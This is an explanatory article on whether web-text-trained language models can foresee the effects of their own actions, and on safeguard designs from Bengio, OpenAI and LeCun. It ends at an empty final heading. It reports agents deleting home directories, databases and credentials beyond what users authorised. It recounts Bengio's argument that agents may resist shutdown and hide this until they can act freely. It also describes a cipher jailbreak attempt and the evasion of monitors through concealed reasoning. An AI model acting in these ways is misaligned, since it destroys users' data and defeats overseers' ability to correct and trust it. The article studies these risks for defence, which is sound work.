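# Whether language models trained on web text can reason about their own actions, and whether safeguards should be built around them

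## Text-trained models, actions and self-knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict how a passage continues by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Companies now also run these models as agents that execute commands, edit files and send messages for users. Researchers disagree about whether learning to predict what other people wrote can teach a model what it is doing when it acts, what its actions will cause, and how it will behave. They also disagree about how much engineers should rely on the model's judgement and how much on checks they build around it.

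### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the usual definition. A language model is a conditional distribution

$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$$

over the next token $x_i$, given the tokens that precede it. During training the network reads a real document and puts a probability on each token in turn, and an optimisation procedure shifts the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Nothing in the formula separates tokens that a person wrote from tokens that the model itself produced a moment earlier.

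A base model is a network trained only to predict web text, and it does not reliably answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model. The base version treats the instruction as a passage to complete. Following a question with another question is a sensible prediction, since questions on the web often appear in lists.

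Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good response. Preference tuning then trains it on pairs of its own answers, labelled with the one people preferred. Developers often add reinforcement learning after that. A person, another model or a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a program does the scoring, such as by testing the model's code, the score is called a verifiable reward.

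*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary software that puts the task and a description of the available tools into the model's context and reads the model's output. The model only generates tokens, so when its output contains a tool call, such as a command to list a directory, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. In this setting, an action is any output that changes what happens next, from a word in a conversation to a command that deletes a file.

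### Which systems have learned only from web text

The description "trained only on web text" fits only base models, and even those loosely. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see what the models were trained on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from crawled sources and including a large collection of academic PDFs. The developers then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, deliberately mixing in instructions and examples of written-out reasoning ("thinking traces") to prepare it for post-training. The base model has therefore already been trained on some text that resembles an assistant's work, though it has not yet learned from the results of its own work. Post-training took about 9 of the roughly 56 days that the developers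 spent on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The leading products of 2026 are not text-only systems in this sense. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models as training data, followed by post-training toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model adds prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. By 2025, the programming agent GPT-5-Codex had already learned on real coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they passed, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025).

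In web text, other people chose the words and met the consequences, and the network's predictions had no effect on the next line. In reinforcement learning, the network's own output is carried out or graded, and its weights are adjusted according to the result. The training data then include the model's own actions and at least some of their consequences. An argument that text prediction cannot teach a model about its own actions may therefore be correct for base models but settle little about GPT-6 Astra, which also went through reinforcement learning. Nor would a success by GPT-6 Astra show that text alone would have been enough. For the products, the important questions are which tasks the reinforcement learning covered and how far its lessons carry over to others. For example, a coding agent may have encountered thousands of failing tests in training but never a colleague whose only copy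 of a dataset it had just deleted.

Outsiders can seldom trace an ability to a particular stage of training, because developers such as Anthropic describe their training mix as proprietary. Open releases make it possible to compare stages. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, to let others study how the earlier data affect the outcome.

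### Three abilities and a full disk

Suppose a shared server's disk is nearly full, and an employee asks an agent to free some space. The agent has permission to delete files, and the disk holds caches, old logs, the output of past experiments and a few backups whose owners left no note. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can mask a command that destroys data.

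To handle the request well, the agent would have to reason about its own actions. That phrase covers at least three abilities, which researchers can test separately.

Knowing what follows from an action is the most familiar. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, give the standard formal statement, a transition probability

$$\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a),$$

which is the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Text holds a good deal of this knowledge, since people write down what happens when someone knocks over a bottle. Hu and Shu nevertheless argue that models trained merely on text miss what people learn by trying things and seeing the result. A tester can describe a state and an action, ask the model for the next state and compare the answer with what really happens. On the server, the agent would have to foresee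 that the usual Unix delete command has no trash folder behind it, and that removing a log file frees no space while a running program still holds the file open. It would also have to notice when a backup sits on the same volume as the original. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, cite a case from 2026 in which an agent erased a company's production database along with the backup on that volume.

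People mostly treat their own output as a choice, rather than as evidence, without effort, which makes this ability harder to notice. An example from Andreas shows why it is difficult for a language model. Partway through a sentence about the best evidence concerning rutabagas, a model happens to draw the word "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must now write like someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient, although the word was only a random draw. This is correct behaviour for a text predictor, because in a real document the word would be evidence about the author.

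When an agent issues a command to delete a directory named "old_runs", it should not treat the command as evidence about whether anyone still uses that directory. In the human records from which the model learned, such commands did indicate that a directory was unused, because the administrator who typed them had usually checked first. Statisticians call a hidden factor of this sort, which influences both the action and its outcome, a confounder. They distinguish observing an action from setting it from outside, which they call an intervention and write as $do(a)$. A tester can ask the model how likely it is that the directory is in use, let the model issue the command, and ask again before any result comes back. The model's estimate should stay the same.

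Self-prediction is a model's forecast of how it will behave in a described situation, including how likely it is to succeed. To test it, researchers can collect the forecast, put the model in the situation many times and compare the forecast with the results. The agent on the server would have to predict whether it will stop and ask when it finds a file with no known owner, and estimate the chance that it can free, say, 200 gigabytes without removing anything a colleague needs. An agent with good estimates could hand the job back before touching a file. General competence does not guarantee good estimates. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor on factual questions, but also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

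A model may have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, it could describe exactly what a delete command does and still wrongly predict whether it will use one. Real incidents rarely show which ability failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes a handful of cases in which the OpenAI model, running with full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach), tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and deleted the user's whole home directory. OpenAI called it an "honest mistake". The published account is consistent with either the model failing to foresee what the command would do, or the model writing down an assumption about the variable and then relying on it as if it had checked.

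The three abilities also don't guarantee good conduct. Qu and colleagues built a scenario close to the server example, with a casual request to tidy a directory containing two trash files, two project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agent products in their illustration deleted the credentials. The researchers treat this as a failure to infer what the user had authorised, which they distinguish from a lack of capability. An agent can foresee that a file will be permanently lost and still delete it because it has misjudged whose decision that was. On paired scenarios, removing the paragraph that spelled out the user's consent raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 0% to 17.1%.

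None of these tests can show whether the model is conscious. They compare a described next state with the real one, an estimate before a command with the estimate after it, and a forecast with a record of behaviour. A system could pass all of them with or without any experience of acting. Andreas similarly applies "belief" and "goal" to language models only in the sense in which they apply to a robot's route planner. Failing the tests would not show that a model lacks consciousness, since people are conscious and often predict their own behaviour badly. Asking the model directly does not settle the question either. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude Opus 5 assigned a higher probability than earlier models did to its own moral patienthood, meaning that its interests count morally, but it also often noted that it cannot introspect reliably.

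### Rules in the weights and checks outside them

However well a model can reason about its actions, someone has to decide which checks, if any, its output must pass before it changes files. An external safeguard is a check or limit that works outside the model's weights, such as a permission rule, a sandbox, a classifier that screens commands, or a request for human approval. A rule taught in training is stored in the weights and makes some outputs less probable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "model-level" and "product-level" mitigations.

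OpenAI used both training and a sandbox to protect against data loss in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had observed that its coding models attempted destructive actions more often when they encountered a user's edits, so during reinforcement learning it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The product also runs commands in a sandbox that, by default, limits file edits to the current workspace and blocks network access. The user must approve any command that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox protects files outside the workspace even if the training fails, but it does not protect files inside the workspace.

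On the shared server, training might produce an agent that tends to ask before deleting a stranger's backup. An external safeguard might be an account that can delete only from the cache directories, or a screening rule like one in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which flags commands that permanently delete files or database records when the agent could have moved them to a trash folder. On a full disk, that rule would soon get in the way of the task, because files in a trash folder on the same disk still take up space. A person would then have to approve the permanent deletion.

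Some cases are borderline. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never touch the backups", does not count as an external safeguard here because, although it comes from outside the weights, it works only if the model follows it. A second language model that reviews each command does count because it can block the command whatever the first model produces, though it may have its own weaknesses. OpenAI combines the two approaches for GPT-6 Astra. It regards the model's own alignment as primary and also monitors all tool-using sessions.

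The results of Qu and colleagues suggest that both the model and the agent product around it affect how often an agent exceeds its authorised scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. Its weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from outside them. The rates were lowest in OpenHands, the product that asks before continuing, but the products also differ in their prompts and tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking. Within a single product, changing the model moved the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

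## Two views of what text teaches about acting

Changing the product around a model can change how often an agent oversteps, but the model still generates the commands. How good those commands can become depends partly on what a network can learn by predicting human writing, which researchers were debating before ChatGPT existed. Sceptics hold that text lacks something a system needs to reason about acting. Their opponents reply that people put most of what the system needs into their writing.

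### Pearl's three levels

The most exact sceptical argument comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what seeing one thing suggests about another, written $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention concern what will happen if someone acts, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. The effect of doubling a price cannot be predicted from sales data alone, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. Counterfactual questions, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen.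 One of Pearl's examples is whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that information from one level almost never settles a question on a higher one. Pearl concluded that a machine that optimises any property of its observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", stays on the first level, association. Next-token prediction seems to fit that description, since training scores the network on how well it predicts the words that came next. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised learning under association, and it lists multi-armed bandits, programs that try options and record the payoffs, under intervention.

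An invented example shows why the levels stay apart. Suppose a server holds 1,000 directories, half of them in use. The administrators check before deleting, though not perfectly, and they remove 380 unused directories and 20 that are in use. Each of those 20 deletions costs a colleague some work. A learner that sees only a log of deletions and losses finds 20 losses in 400 deletions, so $P(\text{loss} \mid \text{delete}) = 0.05$. An agent that deleted directories without checking would do much more damage. Pearl's formula for this situation averages over the confounder $z$, here whether the directory is in use:

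$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Deleting a directory in use always causes a loss and deleting an unused one never does, so the result is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The same log could come from a second server on which every directory is in use. There, the administrators delete 400 at random, and the backup system restores all but 20, so an agent that deletes without checking causes a loss only 5% of the time. The learner could not work out which server it is on, even with a longer log or a larger network. If the log also recorded which directories were in use, the learner could apply the formula, but it would have to assume that there was no other hidden factor, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

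In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen describes this as an argument from underdetermination, in which the lower-level facts are compatible with several higher-level answers. The mathematics is sound, but to reach a conclusion about language models, Pearl also needs the premise that they learn from purely observational data and have no other source of causal assumptions.

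### Causal knowledge in written form

Web text differs from the server log because administrators also write about what they do. An administrator may post that half the directories are live and that nobody should delete one without checking for open files. To the network, that sentence is one more observation, but it is about an intervention. Debugging threads contain longer sequences, in which a programmer reports an error, changes a line, finds that the error persists, changes another line and explains why the error has gone. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* describes such material as "information-decision-action-outcome units generated by agents".

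The title refers to Pearl's response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* that he had had to reconsider his proof. He said the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the higher levels. Tiehen similarly argues that although nobody can observe a causal relation directly, the word "cause" is as visible in a document as the word "red". A system confined to association can therefore learn which answers go with which causal questions.

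Pearl still had a narrower objection, that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He had asked it what would have happened to a prisoner facing two riflemen, either of whom could kill him, if one had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner. But Pearl expected that it would need prompting from scratch to answer a question about inoculations with the same causal structure.

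Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) raise a similar doubt in *Causal Parrots*. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text already contained the relevant causal facts, and the model has learned correlations among statements of those facts. On this account, the model recites causal knowledge that people worked out. The paper's tests suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly.

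The conjecture can be tested with a prompt that describes an invented machine whose behaviour no document records. A model that only recites should fail, even if the machine works on a familiar principle. Success on the firing-squad question is poor evidence either way, because Pearl and Mackenzie had published the puzzle with its solution in 2018. The predicted failure on inoculations was an empirical judgement about one product in 2023 and does not follow from the underdetermination result.

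Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its own actions, further weakens Pearl's premise. Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has played many games can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he argued that, without a causal model, the program cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried or combine what it learned from two separate interventions.

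### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them, usually about something outside language.

Bender and Koller imagine an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It has never seen the world above the water, but it learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to replace one of them without the other noticing. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts the cases meant to expose the octopus, in which the remaining speaker asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about a bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could answer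 convincingly only if it understood the speaker's situation.

Part of this argument rests on defining meaning as something that requires a connection to the world outside the text. By that definition, a system that has only text lacks meaning, however well it performs. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument therefore yields no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language, and no strong predictions about models that also receive other kinds of training. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the definition. They deny that reference determines meaning; people use the word "unicorn" competently although unicorns don't exist. They think language models have probably already acquired some key aspects of meaning.

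The catapult example concerns behaviour, and it applies poorly to a model trained on the web. The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas the model was trained on building instructions, physics textbooks and accounts of catapults that fell apart. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also offers evidence against Bender and Koller. It reports that researchers can map the numerical representations of words in language models onto those of vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts. The mapping suggests that text captures much of how visible things resemble one another, but an agent also needs to know whether a particular catapult will hold.

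The octopus argument bears most directly on agents when they have to work out what a user wants. According to *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), systems that learn from text separated from its context form provably impoverished representations of what speakers intend. "Clean up the folder" can mean different things depending on whether it comes from the person who owns the files or from a new colleague who does not know whose they are. Unlike the octopus, which has only the cable, an agent on the shared server can recover some of the missing context by listing the files, checking who owns them and asking.

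### LeCun on consequences

Yann LeCun, who received the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, applies the sceptical view to agents. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. He called this "a very bad way to produce an action". In his account, they lack a world model, which predicts the next state from the current one and an imagined action, as in Hu and Shu's formula. With such a model, a system could compare possible actions before carrying one out.

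In a 2026 interview paraphrased by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, LeCun said that a chatbot describing what will happen if someone drops a glass is reproducing patterns of language from its training data and has no internal simulation of the event. A person about to cross a road imagines both stepping out now and waiting a few seconds. In LeCun's view, a language model that writes out its reasoning compares passages by how much they sound like a good plan, without working out how each plan would change the world. He gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

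The example points to a real weakness in text as a source of knowledge about actions. People rarely write down what every reader already knows, so the most obvious consequences of an action may be the least recorded. But the example is an anecdote, with no list of models or count of failures, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly $10^{14}$ bytes through the optic nerves. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But the comparison only counts bytes, and what can be learned from a byte varies greatly. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while one sentence can report the result of a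 ten-year experiment. The calculation also leaves out that a child pushes things over and sees what happens, which may matter more for learning about actions.

LeCun's claim varies in strength. At Brown he said "almost none" of the systems could predict outcomes, but he told Gamble that language models were "completely incapable" of it. He also has a commercial interest in the answer. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, and Gamble's firm is one of its investors. He may still be right, but a few striking failures aren't enough to show complete incapacity.

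He makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is nearly the same as reasoning. This narrows the disagreement considerably. On the shared server, his exception largely covers the effect of a delete command on the file system, but not whether a colleague will need the deleted files next month.

### Predicting a document by modelling its author

The strongest reply to the sceptics starts from how people write documents. In Andreas's account, a person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate, and writes. The network is trained only on the writing, but inferring the author's beliefs and desires helps it predict the next sentence well, because they shape the rest of the text. Training should therefore push the network to represent them, even though nobody labels them in the data.

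Andreas illustrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. One group of its authors believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, with no label for the author's group. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's group with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When he set the initial state to the average for articles by the A group, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time, so the distinction it had learned between authors also influenced what it wrote.

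He finds traces of the same thing in models trained on natural text. He describes a 2021 experiment in which Li and colleagues located the part of a model's internal state that recorded whether a beaker in a laboratory protocol was full. When they edited that part to register the beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. This is evidence against the strong version of LeCun's claim, because part of the network tracked a physical state and affected the choice of action. But the setting was narrow, and tracking a beaker through a short protocol is far easier than foreseeing the effects of an unfamiliar action.

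Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer "approximate, partial" representations of beliefs and goals. In 2022 he expected that reliable agents would need further components, including long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. He regards training on text as a starting point that would let later training through interaction use far fewer resources. This position is compatible with much of what the sceptics say. Developers now build their products in a similar way, with reinforcement learning after text prediction.

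### A simulator of many authors

In an online essay, the pseudonymous writer Janus set out a related picture that treats a base model as a simulator. Given the opening of a document, the network continues it in the manner of whichever character the opening implies, but the network should not be identified with any of those characters. In the comments on *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, defenders of the picture value it as a correction to the idea that a base model is a single agent with its own goals. Many people wrote the training text, so different contexts should bring out different behaviour.

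According to the post, the word "simulator" may add little to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data, and it can mislead. If someone prompts a model for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, even an excellent predictor might return the kind of results people would make up, because a report of that experiment would most likely be an invented one. Similarly, a base model asked for the output of a delete command predicts what people tend to paste into documents, which may differ from what the command would return on the actual disk.

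A model that can represent authors may still have no account of itself. The network trained on the encyclopedia learned to represent three kinds of author but was not itself any of them. Because a model's training text comes from people who disagree, Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold beliefs. He ends by hoping that agents will come to reason about other agents' intentions "and ultimately their own", so he treats self-knowledge as a goal for later research.

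In one online exchange, a sceptic argued that a model could not work out what it is, even if its training data discussed language models at length. The sceptic said it could not learn from the text whether it runs on silicon or on squid brain cells growing in a secret laboratory, and that a prompt could make it write as a superintelligent chicken as easily as an AI. A second participant replied that certainty is the wrong standard, since people cannot rule out being brain cells in a vat either. Language models on computers were common in 2023 and text-predicting squid cells were not, so a model could infer which it probably was. The second participant added that any concept of self would be found in the network's internal features, and that the characters it writes on request are poor evidence about it.

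The reply shows that such an inference is possible, but not that text prediction encourages a model to make it. The network is trained on other people's documents, so the hypothesis "I am producing this text" would be false of nearly all of them. The post on simulators suggests that a capable model might still come to treat a passage as the output of a language model, because reasoning about what sort of text ends up in a training set could improve its predictions. The post calls the idea speculative. The sceptic in the exchange also allowed that an agent built around a language model might develop something like self-awareness by noticing which of its actions affect what it observes.

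Even a correct inference would supply only general knowledge. A model could learn from articles about language models that such systems sometimes invent references, and predict that it will too, but anyone who had read the same articles could make the same prediction. Documents written before the model existed cannot show how often it deletes files without asking. The model might describe what careful administrators do when they find a backup with no owner, and present that as a prediction of its own behavior.

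### Questions of fact between the two views

The two views lead to different predictions about what models can do on several points, but no experiment will settle whether a system that has only read about coconuts knows what "coconut" means.

One question that divides the two views is whether a model can foresee the consequences of an action when no document states the answer. Pearl's remaining objection, the parrot conjecture and LeCun's claim all suggest that it will fail, whereas models should often succeed if text teaches general causal knowledge. Invented mechanisms and unusual combinations of ordinary facts would make good tests, especially on models whose training data researchers can search. LeCun exempts programming and mathematics from his claim, so success would refute it only if it extended to tasks that depend on physical objects or other people's needs.

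The views also differ on whether a network can learn to run its own experiments by reading about other people's. It might learn only the reported results, or it might also learn how to choose an informative test. Lampinen and colleagues have examined the second possibility experimentally.

Andreas's account also implies that a network good at inferring authors will tend to treat its own output as evidence, as in his rutabaga example. Researchers can measure whether models make this mistake when they act and whether later training removes it.

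The test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider who has the same documents and the same record of the model's past answers. If it does no better, general knowledge about language models would be enough to explain its predictions.

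## Three views of where safeguards belong

Companies are deploying agents before researchers have settled how well the models can foresee consequences or predict their own behaviour. Proposals for making agents safe differ in how much they rely on the model that acts. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would have a separate predictor check each action. OpenAI has trained models to reason from a written policy. LeCun would have a planner make decisions instead of the language model, and the planner would consider only actions it predicts to be safe.

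### An independent estimate of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues argue for an outside check on AI agents. They doubt that the current training methods, imitation of people and reinforcement learning, can make an agent trustworthy. Staying switched on and controlling more of its surroundings would help a system reach almost any goal, so an agent trained to reach goals may come to resist shutdown. If it were weaker than its overseers, it would do best to hide this resistance and behave well until it could act freely. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that the agent was safe, and asking it to review its own plan would add little, since the reviewer would have the same goals as the planner.

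They would give the reviewing to a system they call Scientist AI, which has knowledge but no goals of its own. In their account, agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, on how strongly a system pursues goals, and on its "affordances", the range of things it can do in the world. Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities. When an agent proposes an action $a$ in a context $c$, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the surrounding software blocks the action if

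$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, c) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that people set beforehand. The agent could be an ordinary language model with all its faults, because the software relies only on the estimate.

That estimate has to concern an intervention, $do(a)$. A guardrail trained only on the administrators' log from the invented server would estimate a 5% chance of loss. With a 10% threshold, it would allow every unchecked deletion, although half of them would cause a loss. The predictor therefore faces Pearl's problem just as the agent does. Separating the two may still help, because the predictor gains nothing from a particular answer and developers can train it for this one question.

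The paper describes training objectives whose single best solution is the correct set of conditional probabilities, so the estimates should improve as developers use more computing power. The researchers expect more computing power to make current agents more dangerous, and they hope this approach would reverse that. But the probabilities are guaranteed to be correct only if training fully optimises the objective, and only relative to the available data. If no record shows who uses a directory, even a perfect predictor can only report uncertainty, and blocking the deletion leaves the disk full.

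Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Bengio and his colleagues point out that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Losing a cache and losing the only customer database therefore call for different thresholds. Small risks add up, too. An agent that runs 1,000 commands, each with a 0.5% chance of harm, never crosses a 1% threshold but causes five harms on average.

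People could still turn the predictor into an agent, even though it has no goals of its own. Someone could ask it which step would best achieve a goal, carry out the step, report the result and ask again. A harness runs much the same loop around a text predictor. The paper relies on further technical guardrails, security measures and law to prevent this use. The proposal is a research plan that starts with quick partial solutions and moves on to more ambitious ones, and its safety argument is so far theoretical.

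### Training a model to apply a written policy

A permission rule covers the situations its designers thought of. The argument for training is that a model which has learned the principle behind a rule can apply it to situations nobody listed. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to teach models such principles. It identifies two faults in earlier safety training. Models had to answer at once, without working through hard cases, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples rather than read them.

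The method starts from a written policy, divided into categories such as self-harm, violence and illicit behaviour. For each category, the policy defines its terms and explains when the model should comply, refuse, or give a "safe completion", such as support and crisis contacts for someone who mentions suicide. The detailed text for one category is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and the text for all the categories together would not fit into the model's context.

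The researchers then generate examples by giving a reasoning model, trained only to be helpful, a user's request and the relevant part of the policy, and telling it to cite the passages that apply. A second model, the judge, also has the policy and scores each response several times. The researchers use the lowest score, because any single scoring may miss a fault, and keep the responses that score well.

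Before training on these examples, they remove the policy from the prompts, leaving the request, the reasoning that cites the policy, and the answer. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring new answers against the policy. No person wrote any of the training answers. The researchers hide the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning because, if the reward depended on it, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and conceals what it is doing. OpenAI used this reinforcement learning step for its models o1 and o3-mini but not for o1-preview.

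In one sample, a user asked o1 in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments that the police could not trace, and told it not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified the trick and referred to the policy on illicit behaviour. It then refused. In another sample, a user asked for a translation of a sentence that the model was not allowed to write on request. The model worked out that the policy makes an exception for translating a user's own text, and complied.

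The results below describe models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test in Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers to difficult forbidden requests | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Withstanding the most effective tricks for each request | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
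| Following the style rules for self-harm responses | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The jump in the last row is partly due to OpenAI rewriting the rules after it trained o1-preview. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in much more than their safety training. An experiment on a version of the smaller o1-mini gives a cleaner comparison. The model did much better with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning than with no safety training, though it also refused more harmless requests. Either method alone gave intermediate results. Putting the policies in the prompt of a model without safety training worked less well than training on them, but the comparison somewhat favours training because the prompt held only summaries of the policies.

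In the most relevant test of whether principles carry over to new cases, the researchers removed every encoded or non-English example from the safety data. The resulting model still withstood encoded attacks 97% of the time, compared with 65% for a model without safety training and 95% for one trained on all the safety data. For attacks in other languages, the figures were 69%, 44% and 68%. The policy therefore carried over to new forms of request, but the requests were still for familiar forbidden things. The test did not include kinds of harm that the policy didn't mention, and it did not require the model to foresee what a command would do.

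The scores also don't show that a model needs this method to resist manipulation. When human reviewers graded 2,100 attempts to trick each model, o1 scored 0.92 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90. Guan and colleagues describe their method as the first to teach a model the text of its policy directly, so Claude presumably reached its score another way.

OpenAI has since applied safety training to actions as well as answers. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, learned to leave a simulated user's edits alone. The company still recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But it does not regard training as sufficient. Guan and colleagues had warned that the encouraging trend might end as models became more capable. Two years later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged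 that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

### Planning under constraints

LeCun thinks no amount of additional training can make language models safe. In the interview reported by 鉅亨網, he describes training on human feedback or against a written set of principles as a soft constraint that developers add afterwards. Such training makes dangerous outputs rarer, but an input unlike the training data can still produce one. He wants the limits to be part of how a system chooses its actions.

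He calls the alternative objective-driven AI. Before acting, the system uses a world model to simulate many possible sequences of actions. It discards any sequence that would break a safety constraint and picks the remaining one that comes closest to the goal. This can be written as a constrained optimisation:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(\hat{s}_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_t = f(\hat{s}_{t-1}, a_t), \quad g_i(\hat{s}_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } i, t$$

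Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the actions, $f$ is the world model, $\hat{s}_t$ is the state it predicts after step $t$, and $C$ measures how far the final state falls short of the goal. Each $g_i$ is positive when a state violates a particular safety constraint. For the agent clearing the shared server, $C$ might be the number of gigabytes still to free, and one constraint would be that nobody loses a file they need. A language model would still interpret the employee's request.

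LeCun claims that the way such a system is built prevents it from breaking its constraints. This claim is limited because the constraints in the formula apply to the predicted states $\hat{s}_t$, and the actual disk may end up in a different state. He concedes that engineers may design the cost function badly and that the world model may predict wrongly, but he argues that engineers can debug and verify these failures, whereas a language model's errors are opaque. After the file was lost, engineers could in principle find and correct the missing constraint or false prediction.

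Searching over many plans can make prediction errors worse. Suppose the world model is right about almost every directory but wrongly marks one very large dataset as unused. Deleting that dataset frees the most space and appears to break no constraint, so the search will favour it. Bengio's guardrail would make the same mistake if it also classed the dataset as unused, but it would at least be checking a plan that another system had chosen without using the guardrail's predictions.

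"A file that somebody needs" is also hard to express as a function. LeCun favours world models that predict an abstract summary of the next state, without irrelevant detail. To test the constraint, engineers would probably need another trained network to infer people's needs from that summary, and its errors could be as opaque as a language model's.

The best evidence so far comes from small physical tasks. 鉅亨網 describes LeWorldModel, a March 2026 system with only 15 million parameters. It succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. These results support LeCun's claim that a system can learn a world model and plan with it. They don't test whether such a system can respect a constraint that depends on what other people want.

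### OpenAI's combined approach

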